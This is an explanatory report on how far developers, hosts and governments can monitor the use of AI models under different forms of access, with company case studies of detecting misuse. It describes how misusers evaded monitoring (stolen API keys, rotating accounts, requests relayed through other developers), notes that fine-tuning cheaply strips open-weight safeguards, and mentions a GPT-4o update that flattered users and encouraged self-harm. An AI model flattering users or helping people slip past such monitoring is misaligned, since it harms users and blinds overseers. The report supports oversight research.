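# Loss of oversight over how AI models are used, and its effect on governments' preparedness for new risks

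## Who can see how an AI model is used

Post-deployment monitoring means collecting and analysing information about how people use AI models after release and what effects that use has. Companies rely on it to find misuse, such as fraud, hacking or work on weapons. Governments also use it, mostly second-hand, to judge which new risks are real and how soon they need to be ready for them. How much anyone can learn depends on who runs the model, which depends on how its developer made it available.

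### Weights, hosts and users

A trained AI model is in practice a very large file of numbers, called weights. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, explains that the model acquires its weights in training and uses them to turn an input into an output. To run a model, someone loads the weights onto suitable computers, sends in a request and gets back an answer. Anyone who has the file can do this without asking anyone, and can also train the model further on new examples, which changes how it behaves. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private, and users can reach the model only through a service.

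People who have downloaded a model's weights may still lack the hardware to run it. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) estimates that Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model that was among the strongest open-weight models in early 2025, needs at least eight specialist chips at roughly $25,000 each, before the cost of servers and power. By contrast, small versions of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, run on a personal computer. Because of hardware costs, users of the largest open-weight models tend to rent machines or use a commercial service, and so reach the model through a company.

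Using an AI model can involve four parties: the developer trains the model, the host runs it on its computers, the application provider builds the product, and the user types requests into that product. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) gives examples of how companies divide these roles. OpenAI is the developer, host and application provider for ChatGPT. The French company Mistral developed Mistral Large, but Microsoft hosts it. Duolingo built one of its language-learning products on OpenAI's GPT-4, so a learner's exercise passes through Duolingo and then OpenAI. The application provider and the host both receive users' requests, but a developer that is neither receives them only if one of those two passes them on.

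### Three kinds of information

Stein and colleagues divide information about how AI models are used into three kinds. Information on model integration and usage covers which applications build on a model, which industries adopt it and how many requests it handles. Hosts usually have this information. Information on application usage covers what people do inside a particular product, and the application provider is best placed to see it. Information on impacts and incidents covers what happens to people as a result, including accidents and near misses. No single company holds all of this, so researchers have to piece it together from incident reports, surveys and economic statistics.

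In recruitment, for example, a government would want all three kinds of information. A host's figures might show that many recruiters depend on the same model, and records from the recruiters' software would show that they use it to screen CVs. Finding out that the model marks down applicants with certain names would take evidence about the applicants themselves, but the first two kinds of information would still be needed to tell how far the harm had spread. Stein and colleagues compare this with the way the US Food and Drug Administration links a drug's effects across the population to the observations of individual doctors, and then adds a warning label or withdraws the drug. They write that governments and the public have very little of this information about AI.

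### What each party sees

Users reach models by several routes. They can open the developer's own app. They can use other companies' software that sends requests through the developer's programming interface, or API. A cloud company may host the model instead, whether closed or open-weight. Or users can run an open-weight model themselves, on hardware they own or rent, which is self-hosting. In late 2026 the usual defaults were these:

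| Form of access | What the developer sees | What the host sees | What a government sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own app | Accounts, requests and answers | The developer is the host | No usage data, though one company holds records it could ask for |
| Developer's programming interface | Requests and answers, typically for 30 days; little or no stored content for exempt customers | The developer is the host | No usage data; it could ask the developer, or the application provider |
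| Closed model on another company's cloud | No requests or answers, in the main arrangements at Amazon and Google | Traffic as it passes; stores all, some or none of it, depending on the model | No usage data; it would have to ask the cloud company |
| Open-weight model at a commercial host | Nothing | Customer accounts, volumes, times and model names; usually stores no content | No usage data; the host could supply volumes, rarely content |
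| Self-hosting | Nothing after the download | The user is the host and holds everything | No usage data, and no central record to ask for |

Governments get little information by default under any form of access (last column). The exceptions are incident reports that some laws require and a few special cases, such as child sexual abuse images, which cloud companies may report to the authorities. Looser access mainly changes whom a government could ask for information and whether that party has kept any records.

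Even a developer that hosts its own model may have no record of how it was used. OpenAI logs content sent through its programming interface for up to 30 days to detect abuse, but approved customers can have their content excluded from these logs. Under the strictest option, zero data retention, the company keeps neither requests nor answers once it has processed them, according to *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, ended that option by default for its most capable models in June 2026. The company says in *Data retention practices for Covered Models* that it did so because some attacks show up only across many requests.

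Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells access to other firms' models through a service called Bedrock, and runs those models in accounts that their developers cannot enter. For the Claude Fable 5 models, AWS keeps every request and answer for up to 30 days and may have its own staff review them. It passes none of this data to Anthropic, the models' developer, according to AWS's *Data retention*. For an older model such as Claude Opus 4.8, it stores nothing. AWS also offers a separate product, Claude Platform on AWS, for which Anthropic handles the stored data itself. Two businesses could therefore use the same model on AWS but differ in who can review their past use.

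AWS hosts both closed and open-weight OpenAI models on Bedrock but monitors them differently. When an automated filter flags traffic to the closed models, AWS stores it for up to 30 days. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, the open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, are exempt. AWS could technically treat both kinds alike. A likely explanation is that developers of closed models have more bargaining power. Anthropic makes human review a condition of supplying its strongest models, but a developer that has already published its weights can't withhold them to impose such a condition.

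Specialist hosts of open-weight models store even less. Together AI keeps no requests or answers from new customers unless they switch storage on, and Fireworks' *Zero data retention* describes much the same default for open models, with exceptions for certain services. Both companies keep billing data, which could show that a customer sent a million requests overnight but not whether the answers were phishing emails.

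When users host a model themselves, its developer doesn't even have billing data. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) note in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that wherever an open-weight model runs, developers "do not observe inference by default" (inference means running a model). They add that a dedicated host at least knows which model its customers are using, so a developer could arrange some monitoring with it. A company that only rents out computers may not know which model its customers are running.

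### A scale of access

The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* describes openness as a continuum from fully closed to fully open, along which a developer can stop partway and watch what happens, although public argument often treats it as a choice between two options. A developer can offer a model to selected testers, then to paying customers, then to cloud companies, and only then publish the weights.

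Visibility generally falls from closed models to open-weight ones, with exceptions. A closed model under zero data retention leaves fewer records of its use than an open-weight model at a host whose customers have switched storage on. Companies also disagree on how much a host has to keep. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was testing a way to spot misuse across related requests without exposing the content to its staff.

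Open-weight models also make some kinds of oversight easier. CSET points out that outsiders can track many of these models, and the modified versions that others make of them, on public platforms such as Hugging Face, where people publish and download models. Researchers can also examine the weights directly, which they can rarely do with a closed model. This helps with oversight of the models and their publishers, but it reveals little about what people do with copies on their own computers.

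### From GPT-2 to structured access

Concern about losing oversight of how AI models are used predates ChatGPT. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write coherent paragraphs, but withheld the full version. It explained in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that people might use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others or automate abuse and spam. It also urged governments to monitor the spread and effects of AI more systematically. Over the next nine months the company published four versions of increasing size, from 124 million weights to 1.5 billion. It called this staged release and used the time between versions to look for misuse of the smaller ones before publishing the larger ones.

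OpenAI had no usage logs for the versions of GPT-2 it had released, since anyone could download them and run them on their own machine. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) report in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* that they instead monitored websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation, and worked with four outside research groups. They found some people discussing misuse, mostly with a poor grasp of the technology, but no large-scale misuse. This reassured OpenAI enough to publish the full model. The evidence was thin because it covered only people who plan in public, and Solaiman and colleagues acknowledge that states and skilled criminals are much harder to observe.

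OpenAI kept the weights of its next model, GPT-3, and sold access through a programming interface. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons: the revenue paid for its research, few others could afford to run so large a model, and it could cut off customers who caused harm. Hosting the model served both commercial interest and safety, so it is hard to say how much safety influenced the decision. OpenAI later reported that misuse often took different forms from the ones it had feared most, which it learned from hosting the model and had not learned from watching forums.

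*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) named this arrangement and set out a theory of it. Under structured access, the developer keeps the model and lets people use it without giving them a copy. The developer controls who may use the model and for what, and prevents users from getting around those controls by altering or copying it. Shevlane argues for this approach on the grounds that publishing only part of a model cannot block bad uses while allowing good ones. Microsoft researchers, for example, once released a chatbot without the code that makes it produce text, because its answers were often offensive. Users could do nothing with the chatbot as released, but if they found a substitute for the missing code they could use it for anything. The release of GPT-2 was not structured access by this standard, because the smaller versions were worse at everything and OpenAI had no control over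 them once people had copies.

One objection to structured access is that it concentrates power in the companies that own the models. Shevlane replies that giving everyone a copy lets each person use the technology freely but gives them no say over how others use it, which is a good point. Shevlane also argues that governments or independent bodies could set the rules of access, but this depends on institutions that Shevlane was only proposing.

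### Why release cannot be undone

A developer can release a closed model's weights at any time, but it cannot recall them afterwards. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two OpenAI models. In April 2025, an update to the closed model GPT-4o made it flatter users excessively and encourage self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not have done the same with the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month. Taking down the official download slows the spread, but existing copies still work and their owners can pass them on. Weights can also become public before the developer intends. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) recounts that Stability AI meant to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service first,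 but the weights leaked after 12 days.

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it permanently loses the ability to monitor how people use the copies they download. In 2026, Anthropic decided it needed records from customers who had previously left none, so it changed its terms. A developer can't get records this way when its model is running on thousands of private machines.

### From access to preparedness

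These facts suggest that looser access to AI models weakens monitoring, so companies and governments know less about how the models are used, and governments are less prepared for new risks as a result.

Companies with opposite interests support the claim that developers lose sight of how a model is used once they publish its weights. OpenAI (2024) told the US government that it could not have disrupted state-linked hackers who were using its models if it had published the weights, because the hackers could have run the models themselves. OpenAI has a commercial reason to make this argument, since it sells hosted access. Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes its weights, lacks that incentive. Yet *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which Z.AI wrote with the safety organisation Concordia AI, lists developers' loss of visibility first among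 misuse risks.

The later steps in the argument are less certain. A host may keep no records of how a model is used, or may not share them with any government. Preparedness also depends on things other than usage data, such as how quickly open-weight models match the abilities of closed ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review guided by more than 100 experts, supports the final step by arguing that protective measures are hard to design without knowing which risks are most likely. It also finds little evidence on how well such measures work.

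It is also unclear how much danger goes unseen. Kapoor and colleagues surveyed seven kinds of misuse and found that most earlier studies had not established how much risk open-weight models add beyond what closed models and web searches already make possible. They wrote in February 2024, when Llama 2 was a leading open-weight model, and expected the answer to change as models improved.

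## How a company that hosts its own model finds misuse

A company that hosts its own model receives every request, but it still has to find a small number of harmful conversations among millions of messages a day. Anthropic and OpenAI have published accounts of how they look for misuse and what they have found, and Google publishes similar reports. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, the company's staff detect suspicious activity, investigate it, try to identify who is behind it, ban the accounts, improve the safeguards and share what they have learned, roughly in that order.

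### From logs to bans

Every later step depends on logs, which let staff review an account's activity once something looks wrong. Anthropic excludes trusted organisations with zero data retention from its broader searches for misuse.

A company first sorts conversations with automatic classifiers, which are models that estimate whether a conversation breaks its rules. Some classifiers only flag conversations for later attention, while others work in real time. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) of Anthropic write in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* that safeguards on Anthropic's most capable models now block requests for ransomware or mass data theft as they come in. Security professionals often need help with the same tasks as attackers, so Anthropic runs a verification programme that lets them continue their work.

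Classifiers flag some harmless conversations and miss some concerning ones. In *Clio*, Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), also at Anthropic, had a Claude model rate a random sample of conversations from 1 to 5 for how concerning they were, then compared the ratings with the classifiers' flags. The two broadly agreed across groups of similar conversations, with a correlation of 0.71. But the classifiers had often flagged Dungeons & Dragons players discussing monsters' combat statistics and people who wanted help with their CVs, perhaps because CVs are full of personal details. They often missed translations of sexually explicit text, and they caught only 31% of the conversations in a group that asked for unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes. These figures are two years old and depend on another model's ratings being correct, so they are a rough guide at best.

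Some misuse looks harmless in any single conversation and shows up only when staff link accounts. Tamkin and colleagues found many accounts asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke the rules, but the accounts belonged to one automated operation. Another case came to light because many accounts had used the same elaborate prompt. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes one person in Bangladesh who rotated through 29 Claude accounts to mass-produce fake news.

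Some people use much larger networks of accounts to try to copy the model, by collecting its answers and training another model on them. AI companies call this distillation. OpenAI linked more than 15,000 accounts to one such campaign, according to The News International's *ChatGPT under attack?* (2026).

Linking accounts works less well when the account holder is not the person using the model. One hacktivist, a hacker with political motives, ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen API keys, the codes that let a customer's software use the model. The hacktivist's requests blended in with those of the keys' real owners. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* describes another case, in which Anthropic says that the Chinese developers Moonshot and DeepSeek quietly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude and presented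 its answers as their own. These customers therefore did not know they were using Claude, and one of them was probably affiliated with the Chinese military.

Once a classifier or a pattern raises suspicion, people review the case. At Anthropic, a small number of authorised staff may read conversations that its systems have flagged. Sometimes the first lead comes from outside the company. Two of the nine influence operations in Anthropic's September 2026 report came to light through tips. One tip came from researchers who track the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation, and the other from OpenAI, which had noticed a repeat offender on its own service. Anthropic could confirm both cases from its records, but it might not have looked at those accounts without the tips.

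Investigators then try to identify the users, who often reveal identifying details themselves. Three Iranian operations used VPNs to disguise their locations when accessing Claude and registered with foreign phone numbers, but their operators named their employers in conversation and had the model draft documents with official footers. Anthropic checked these disclosures against public sources before naming the institutions.

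A banned user can open another account or move to a different model. Anthropic expected the operator in Bangladesh to come back, so it built automatic detection based on that person's habits. Other investigations also inform safeguards. After studying a year of cyber cases, Guru and colleagues' team extended the classifiers to cover the techniques that the most dangerous users favoured. It also began developing ways to detect attacks in which an AI agent carries out many steps on its own.

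Anthropic tells authorities about cases of misuse "where appropriate", which leaves the decision to the company unless a law requires a report. It gives other companies details such as web addresses and account names so they can search their own platforms, and it publishes selected cases.

### Studying conversations in aggregate

Classifiers mostly find the kinds of misuse that someone thought of in advance. To find other kinds, a company needs to know what people are doing with its model in general, but its staff can't read millions of private conversations. Anthropic built a system called Clio, short for "Claude insights and observations", which has AI models do the reading. As Tamkin and colleagues describe it, a run has six steps:

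1. A model reads each conversation and notes a few attributes, such as the task the user wanted done. Its instructions tell it to leave out private information. Ordinary code adds simple facts, such as the number of turns.
2. Another model converts each task description into a list of numbers, so that descriptions with similar meanings get similar numbers. A standard algorithm called k-means then groups the descriptions that lie close together.
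3. Clio discards any group that contains too few conversations or too few separate accounts.
4. A model looks at samples from each remaining group and writes a title and a short summary, again without private information.
5. A model checks each summary and removes any group whose summary still reveals something private.
6. Clio arranges the groups into a hierarchy, so that an analyst can start from a broad heading such as writing and work down to something as narrow as formulaic text for search engines.

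The rules in steps 3 and 5 do most to protect users' privacy from the analysts. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from systems like this, gives 50 conversations as an example of a minimum group size. In its description, the check in step 5 grades each summary from 1 (contains names or other direct identifiers) to 5 (contains only general details). A summary that pointed to a small group, such as a village of 100 people or a firm of 15, would also count as private.

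Tamkin and colleagues tested whether Clio's groups match what people talk about by using conversations whose topics they already knew. They had a model generate 19,476 chats in several languages, starting from broad categories and working down through narrower ones to individual conversations. Clio then grouped the chats without seeing the categories. It put 94% of them in the right broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing. This is good evidence that Clio can measure common uses, but much weaker evidence that it can find misuse, which is rare and often disguised.

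Tamkin and colleagues also tested Clio on one sample of 5,000 real conversations and found no private information in the groups that reached analysts. Clio offers no mathematical guarantee of privacy because such guarantees are hard to apply to free text. One method that provides such a guarantee is differential privacy, which limits how much any output can reveal about one person.

When Anthropic uses Clio to look for misuse, it relaxes the privacy rules by dropping the minimum group size and the final privacy check. Staff can also trace a result back to individual accounts, though only a few authorised people may see the output. Nobody reads the conversations in research on general usage. In a safety search, nobody reads them during the first pass, but investigators may then read the conversations behind a suspicious group. This is one reason people object to wider monitoring on privacy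 grounds.

Safety runs of Clio found the search-engine network and a group of accounts reselling access to Claude. Anthropic also ran Clio in October 2024, when it released a model that could operate a computer, and before that year's US elections, because it did not know what misuse to expect. Most of the election-related activity it removed was ordinary campaigning, such as writing campaign material, which its rules prohibit. Anthropic could not easily have learned this from a classifier trained to look for deepfakes or impersonation. Clio costs about $49 per 100,000 conversations.

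Clio's main weakness is that it finds only patterns that recur across many conversations. One person who asked for help with a biological weapon would not form a group, so the request might never appear in the results. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that Clio cannot prove that a particular kind of misuse is absent. A company therefore still needs classifiers for the rare, severe cases it can anticipate.

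### The study of 832 banned accounts

Guru and colleagues studied a much smaller group in much more detail: 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for cyber-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. They summarized what each user had done, identified the attack techniques in each summary, and matched them to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that security teams use to describe attacks. This produced 13,873 observations across 482 techniques, covering all 14 of the catalogue's tactics. A tactic is an attacker's aim at a particular stage, such as getting into a network or stealing data from it.

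Guru and colleagues then scored each account from 0 to 100 by adding three parts: the actor's threat profile, the model's contribution to the harm the actor asked for, and the actual or potential impact. Security teams usually multiply such factors, so a zero for any one of them makes the whole risk zero. Adding them identifies two kinds of case that multiplication would hide: a beginner with no bad intent who produces a dangerous tool by accident, and a criminal who has built working malware but has no known victim. The drawback is that a high score means a case is worrying but doesn't predict that an attack would succeed.

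In the first six months, about 33% of the accounts scored as medium risk or higher. In the second six months, 56% did.

Most users wanted help preparing for attacks. Claude helped 69% of users develop tools, nearly always malware, and the typical account used 16 different techniques. Far fewer used Claude once they were inside someone's network. 54 accounts (6.5%) used it to move from one compromised machine to others, and their risk scores averaged 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole sample. Guru and colleagues call such movement the strongest marker of a high-risk actor, but the link is partly due to their scoring, which gives such techniques the most weight.

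Two traditional warning signs, an actor's technical skill and the number of techniques they used, correlated only weakly with the rest of the score (0.28 and 0.27). A suspected state-sponsored espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 scored the maximum of 100, though it used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts. It stood out because its operators had connected Claude to a set of hacking tools and let it carry out much of the operation itself. A government that judged attackers by their skill or the range of their methods could have underrated this campaign.

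The rise from 33% to 56% is weaker evidence about attackers in general than it seems to be. Guru and colleagues selected these accounts from a larger number of bans because they had enough detail about them to identify techniques. Someone who asked a few vague questions, or hid their purpose well, would be less likely to get into the sample. The percentages therefore describe only attackers whom Anthropic caught and understood. A rising share of dangerous accounts also doesn't show that the number of attackers is rising.

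Better detection may also explain part of the increase, as Guru and colleagues concede. If Anthropic's investigators became better at spotting live intrusions halfway through the year, the second half would contain more high-scoring accounts even without any change in attackers' behavior. The score draws on the company's safety classifiers, so an improved classifier could raise scores directly.

There are some signs that the rise is real. The median number of techniques per account was 16 in both halves of the year, so the rise probably doesn't come from investigators gathering more about each account. Tool development fell by 12% and phishing by 8.6%, while exploring the accounts on a victim's network rose by 8.9% and automated removal of data by 6.2%. Attackers seem to have used Claude more during attacks and less in preparing for them, but better detection of live intrusions would produce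 the same shift. To separate the two explanations, Anthropic could run one fixed set of detectors over both halves, but only on conversations it had kept. The rise is probably at least partly real, but the study can't show how much.

Despite these problems, the study gave defenders information they could not easily have got elsewhere. Anthropic contributed eleven months of the data to the 2026 edition of Verizon's Data Breach Investigations Report, and it is talking to MITRE about adding categories for attacks that AI agents run.

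### Who misused Claude, and for what

Before releasing a model, a company can test whether the model can write malware or persuasive propaganda. Such tests can't show who will want this material, or which parts of their work they will hand over to the model. Anthropic's September 2026 report covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including hacking, fraud, surveillance and biological misuse.

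The hackers were more varied than their methods suggested. One group had links to Midnight Blizzard, a Russian state espionage group, and targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. A Chinese-speaking espionage operation targeted about 50, and two of its operators were undergraduates, one of whom was applying for an offensive hacking job at a security company. The hacktivist with the stolen keys apparently worked alone and broke into at least 14 of 42 targets connected with European politics. Anthropic concludes that the sophistication of an attack is no longer a reliable sign of who is behind it. This matters because governments often respond differently to a foreign state than to a lone criminal, and they used to be able to guess which they faced from the quality of the attack.

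The tasks that people delegated were often surprising too. The Russian group had AI agents check whether security products had detected its tools, and rebuild any that had been detected. People still chose the targets and reviewed what the group had stolen. In the Central African Republic, a Russian-speaking operator behind a propaganda radio station used Claude to write employment contracts that required political loyalty, score the staff's articles and recommend whom to dismiss. A tester could easily have found that Claude can draft a contract, but would have had little reason to consider that a risk.

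The clearest examples of AI replacing staff are in surveillance. According to Anthropic, a Chinese unit that collects intelligence on religious affairs once needed many teams of analysts, and now produces thousands of investigations a month from a single office. Another operator, who spoke no Arabic, used Claude to try to recruit informants in Syria who could report on Uyghur fighters. Claude drafted messages in the regional dialect and translated the replies as they arrived. Anthropic needed usage records to learn that someone was using the model to recruit informants, and whom they were trying to reach, because a capability test might have shown only that it could handle the dialect.

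Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable and new, so they can't be used to estimate how common any kind of misuse is. All but one, a case of distillation, involved the company's less capable models. Anthropic attributes the lack of hacking cases involving its Fable and Mythos models to their stronger safeguards, but undetected misuse could also be part of the explanation.

The company also cannot see what happens to an influence operation's material after it leaves Claude, so it relies on public posts, other companies' data and outside researchers to find out. It rates each operation on the Breakout Scale, whose six categories range from content confined to one community on one platform to much wider public exposure. Most of the content it found drew little or no genuine engagement.

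Outsiders cannot inspect Anthropic's logs, but some of its findings match independent work. Microsoft had published a report in July 2026 on one of the Russian group's methods. The commercial surveillance platform in another case closely matched a product that journalists at Forbidden Stories had described in 2023, based on leaked files.

### OpenAI's reports

OpenAI publishes its cases more often and in smaller batches. Its latest report, *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations*, from October 2026, covers two influence operations. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes the first, in which Russian operators ran a fake research centre that worked to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America. The centre's local employees apparently did not know whom they were working for. In the second, Iranian operators invented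 seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles under their names in about a dozen outlets.

The Russian group used ChatGPT mainly to write internal reports for a superior, though it also created some fake leaked documents and audio scripts with it, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). Employees produced much of the centre's published research without ChatGPT. OpenAI put the operation in Category 5 of the Breakout Scale, the highest rating it has given to an operation it disrupted. That rating does not measure harm from AI, because a company can find a far-reaching operation through its model even when the model did little to spread it.

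Both companies learned a great deal from this sort of office work. A progress report can reveal an operation's staff, targets and plan, while a fake social media post reveals only one message. But the report's author may be exaggerating to impress a superior. Records in fraud cases can be unreliable in the same way. In OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026), scammers' own records suggested that one network was dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and making thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could not verify either claim.

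Even a minor use of a model can expose a larger operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) describes how an investigation into AI-generated social media posts led to the International Burke Institute, a supposed think tank with a website full of academic articles. OpenAI checked 36 of the articles and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere, some under the wrong author's name. None of the website's articles came from OpenAI's models. The company could not work out how the Russian operators were connected to a handful of people in Israel who seemed to represent the institute. The institute disputed press coverage of the findings, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations*. Readers can check the copied articles themselves, but they have to rely on OpenAI to identify which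 ChatGPT accounts were used to write the posts.

One case in the February report involved a single ChatGPT user, whom OpenAI linked to Chinese law enforcement. The user asked for help planning a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, and the model refused. The same user also had ChatGPT edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without the model's help. The status reports described a much larger effort to silence critics of the Chinese government, with at least hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and AI models that the organisation ran on its own systems. OpenAI found online activity that matched parts of this description. It had no records from the locally run models, and learned of their role only because the user had put the status reports into ChatGPT.

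## How looser access removes information about use

An invented case of fraud shows which information disappears under different forms of access.

Suppose six people run a fake investment scheme. They use a model to write to victims, translate the replies and draft a weekly report for their boss. If they do this in the developer's own app, the developer has their accounts, payment details, messages and reports. One flagged message could lead its staff to a shared payment card, then to the other accounts, and then to a report listing how many people the gang has contacted and in which countries. The developer could ban the accounts, warn other companies and go to the police. It might miss the gang at first, but it would probably still have the evidence if a tip came in two weeks later.

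### Closed models under contracts that limit retention

Now suppose the gang uses a customer-messaging product from a small software firm that has a zero data retention agreement with the developer. The developer's classifiers still check each request as it arrives, but a polite message about investment returns looks like ordinary marketing. The developer keeps no copy, and it can't link the six accounts because every request reaches it under the software firm's name. An investigator could still ask the firm, which knows who its customers are and may have kept their messages. If the firm didn't keep them, they can't be recovered.

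The developer therefore sees each request only briefly and keeps no history of them. OpenAI acknowledges that its existing safety systems for these customers evaluate each interaction separately. Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave Axios an example of what such systems can miss. Someone might ask about weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation, and about remote access or what security tools can detect in another. Either question could come from a security professional, but together they might point to an attack.

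Both big American developers have been revising these terms. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, the 30-day minimum applied to six models by November 2026: versions 5 to 5.2 of Fable and Mythos. As a temporary exception, eligible customers can now use the Fable models with zero data retention for their own internal business applications while Anthropic introduces a replacement called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Real-time classifiers still apply.

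Under the replacement, customers can keep the monitoring data in their own cloud storage. When the automated systems flag something, the alert goes to the customer and nobody at Anthropic reads it, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*. OpenAI's Private Safety Processing, which it was testing in August, sends the company only a narrow safety signal. OpenAI requires customers who combine it with zero data retention to set up storage that they control.

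In the invented case, Anthropic's system would alert the software firm, which could look up the gang and close its accounts. If the firm belonged to the gang, the alert would go to the fraudsters. OpenAI's system would alert OpenAI to a problem, but without the messages its staff would struggle to work out the scheme or describe it to anyone else. Both systems preserve some ability to stop misuse, but much less of the detail that the companies' threat reports depend on.

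Even under zero retention, OpenAI keeps images for manual review if its systems flag them as possible child sexual abuse material, because US law requires it to report such material. Developers can evidently make exceptions for a specific kind of harm without keeping everything else.

### Closed models on a government's own systems

A closed model can also run where its developer cannot see how it is used. The best evidence comes from a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. US defence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and since March 2025 the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to drop contract restrictions on using its models for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The government designated the company a supply chain risk, and Anthropic sued.

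The government argued, among other things, that Anthropic might interfere with its models during a military operation, so the court had to consider what the company could see and do. Judge Rita Lin set out the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Once Anthropic has supplied the model, it has no access to it and cannot view the Pentagon's prompts, change the model or shut it down. Claude Gov has a limited monitor that gives prompts a risk score, but Anthropic can't see the scores and the monitor can't block anything. The two restrictions are therefore promises in a contract that Anthropic cannot enforce by technical means, and it cannot directly see whether the Pentagon keeps them.

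Anthropic had an obvious reason to say this, since a company that cannot reach a model can hardly sabotage it. The government had the opposite interest, but it didn't dispute the evidence and backed away from its claim that Anthropic had a back door. Anthropic's account is therefore better evidence than most company statements about monitoring.

Before the lawsuit, Anthropic had reportedly claimed that it could see enough of the Pentagon's operations to be comfortable with every use of its model. A source quoted in Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) doubted that claim in February. By April, Anthropic was telling an appeals court that it had no visibility once the Pentagon deployed a model, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). The two claims seem inconsistent, though perhaps the earlier one rested on conversations with officials and contractors.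 A Pentagon official complained that an Anthropic executive, speaking to a software vendor, had questioned the use of Claude in one operation. The executive can't have learned about that use from the prompts.

A federal appeals court in Washington upheld a separate designation in September by two votes to one, as ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reported. The majority relied on Claude's built-in restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute, and neither depends on Anthropic being able to monitor how its models are used. Anthropic asked for a rehearing in October, and the case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

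Secrecy alone does not explain Anthropic's lack of access. OpenAI says its own Pentagon agreement limits deployment to the cloud, keeps its safety systems running and keeps OpenAI staff with security clearances "in the loop". OpenAI wrote this while defending a controversial contract, and "in the loop" could mean many things, but its account suggests that a developer can negotiate some oversight of classified use.

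The Pentagon and its contractors hold whatever records exist of Claude Gov's use, so in this case part of a government knows more than the developer does. But those records cover the government's own use of AI, so they are little help in spotting criminals. Anthropic also couldn't tell anyone outside the Pentagon whether the Pentagon had kept to the contract.

### Open-weight models at a commercial host

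Suppose next that the six fraudsters rent access to an open-weight model from a specialist host. The model's developer learns nothing about their use. The host has their account and payment card details and a record of, say, 40,000 requests a week to one named model, but usually has none of the messages.

That is enough to help the police if a victim's complaint has already led them to the card, because the host can confirm who paid and how heavily they used the model. But the host couldn't discover the scheme from that information alone, because thousands of honest customers send requests in similar volumes. The host could start keeping content if it became suspicious, but it couldn't recover earlier content.

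A ban would also be less effective than with a closed model. The host can close the account, but the gang can take the same prompts to another host that runs the same model. The developer of a closed model can at least set conditions for every company that supplies it.

A government may not even know which company to ask about a model's use. Casper and colleagues point out that open-weight models are often modified and redistributed many times, across several countries. One company may train a model, someone else may alter it, and a host elsewhere may offer the altered version under a new name. A government that wanted usage figures for the original would need to identify the variants and then find everyone who hosted them.

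### Self-hosted open-weight models

If the gang downloads the weights and runs the model on its own machine, no company receives its requests. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), lists measures that closed developers can take against misuse but that become permanently impossible once a model's weights are public: detecting and disrupting misuse, controlling who has access, improving safeguards when weaknesses emerge, and withdrawing the model.

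Only the first of these is obviously about information, but the others produce it too. When a company bans an account, it can watch for the same person coming back, as Anthropic did with the fake-news operator in Bangladesh. When it updates a safeguard, it can get some idea from the number of blocked requests of how many people were relying on the gap. If it withdraws a model, customers who depended on it are likely to complain. A developer that has published its model's weights gets none of this feedback.

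Safeguards built into a model remain when its weights are released, but a determined user can soon remove them. Casper and colleagues report that in outside tests, even methods designed to resist tampering have held up for only several hundred steps of further training. Some newer approaches resist thousands of steps, but overcoming them may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. External filters are even easier to avoid, because whoever runs the model can leave them out. Thousands of text models trained specifically to drop their safeguards are already in circulation. A closed model's refusals leave a record of what people tried to do, but a self-hosted model may not refuse, and if it does, only the user sees the refusal.

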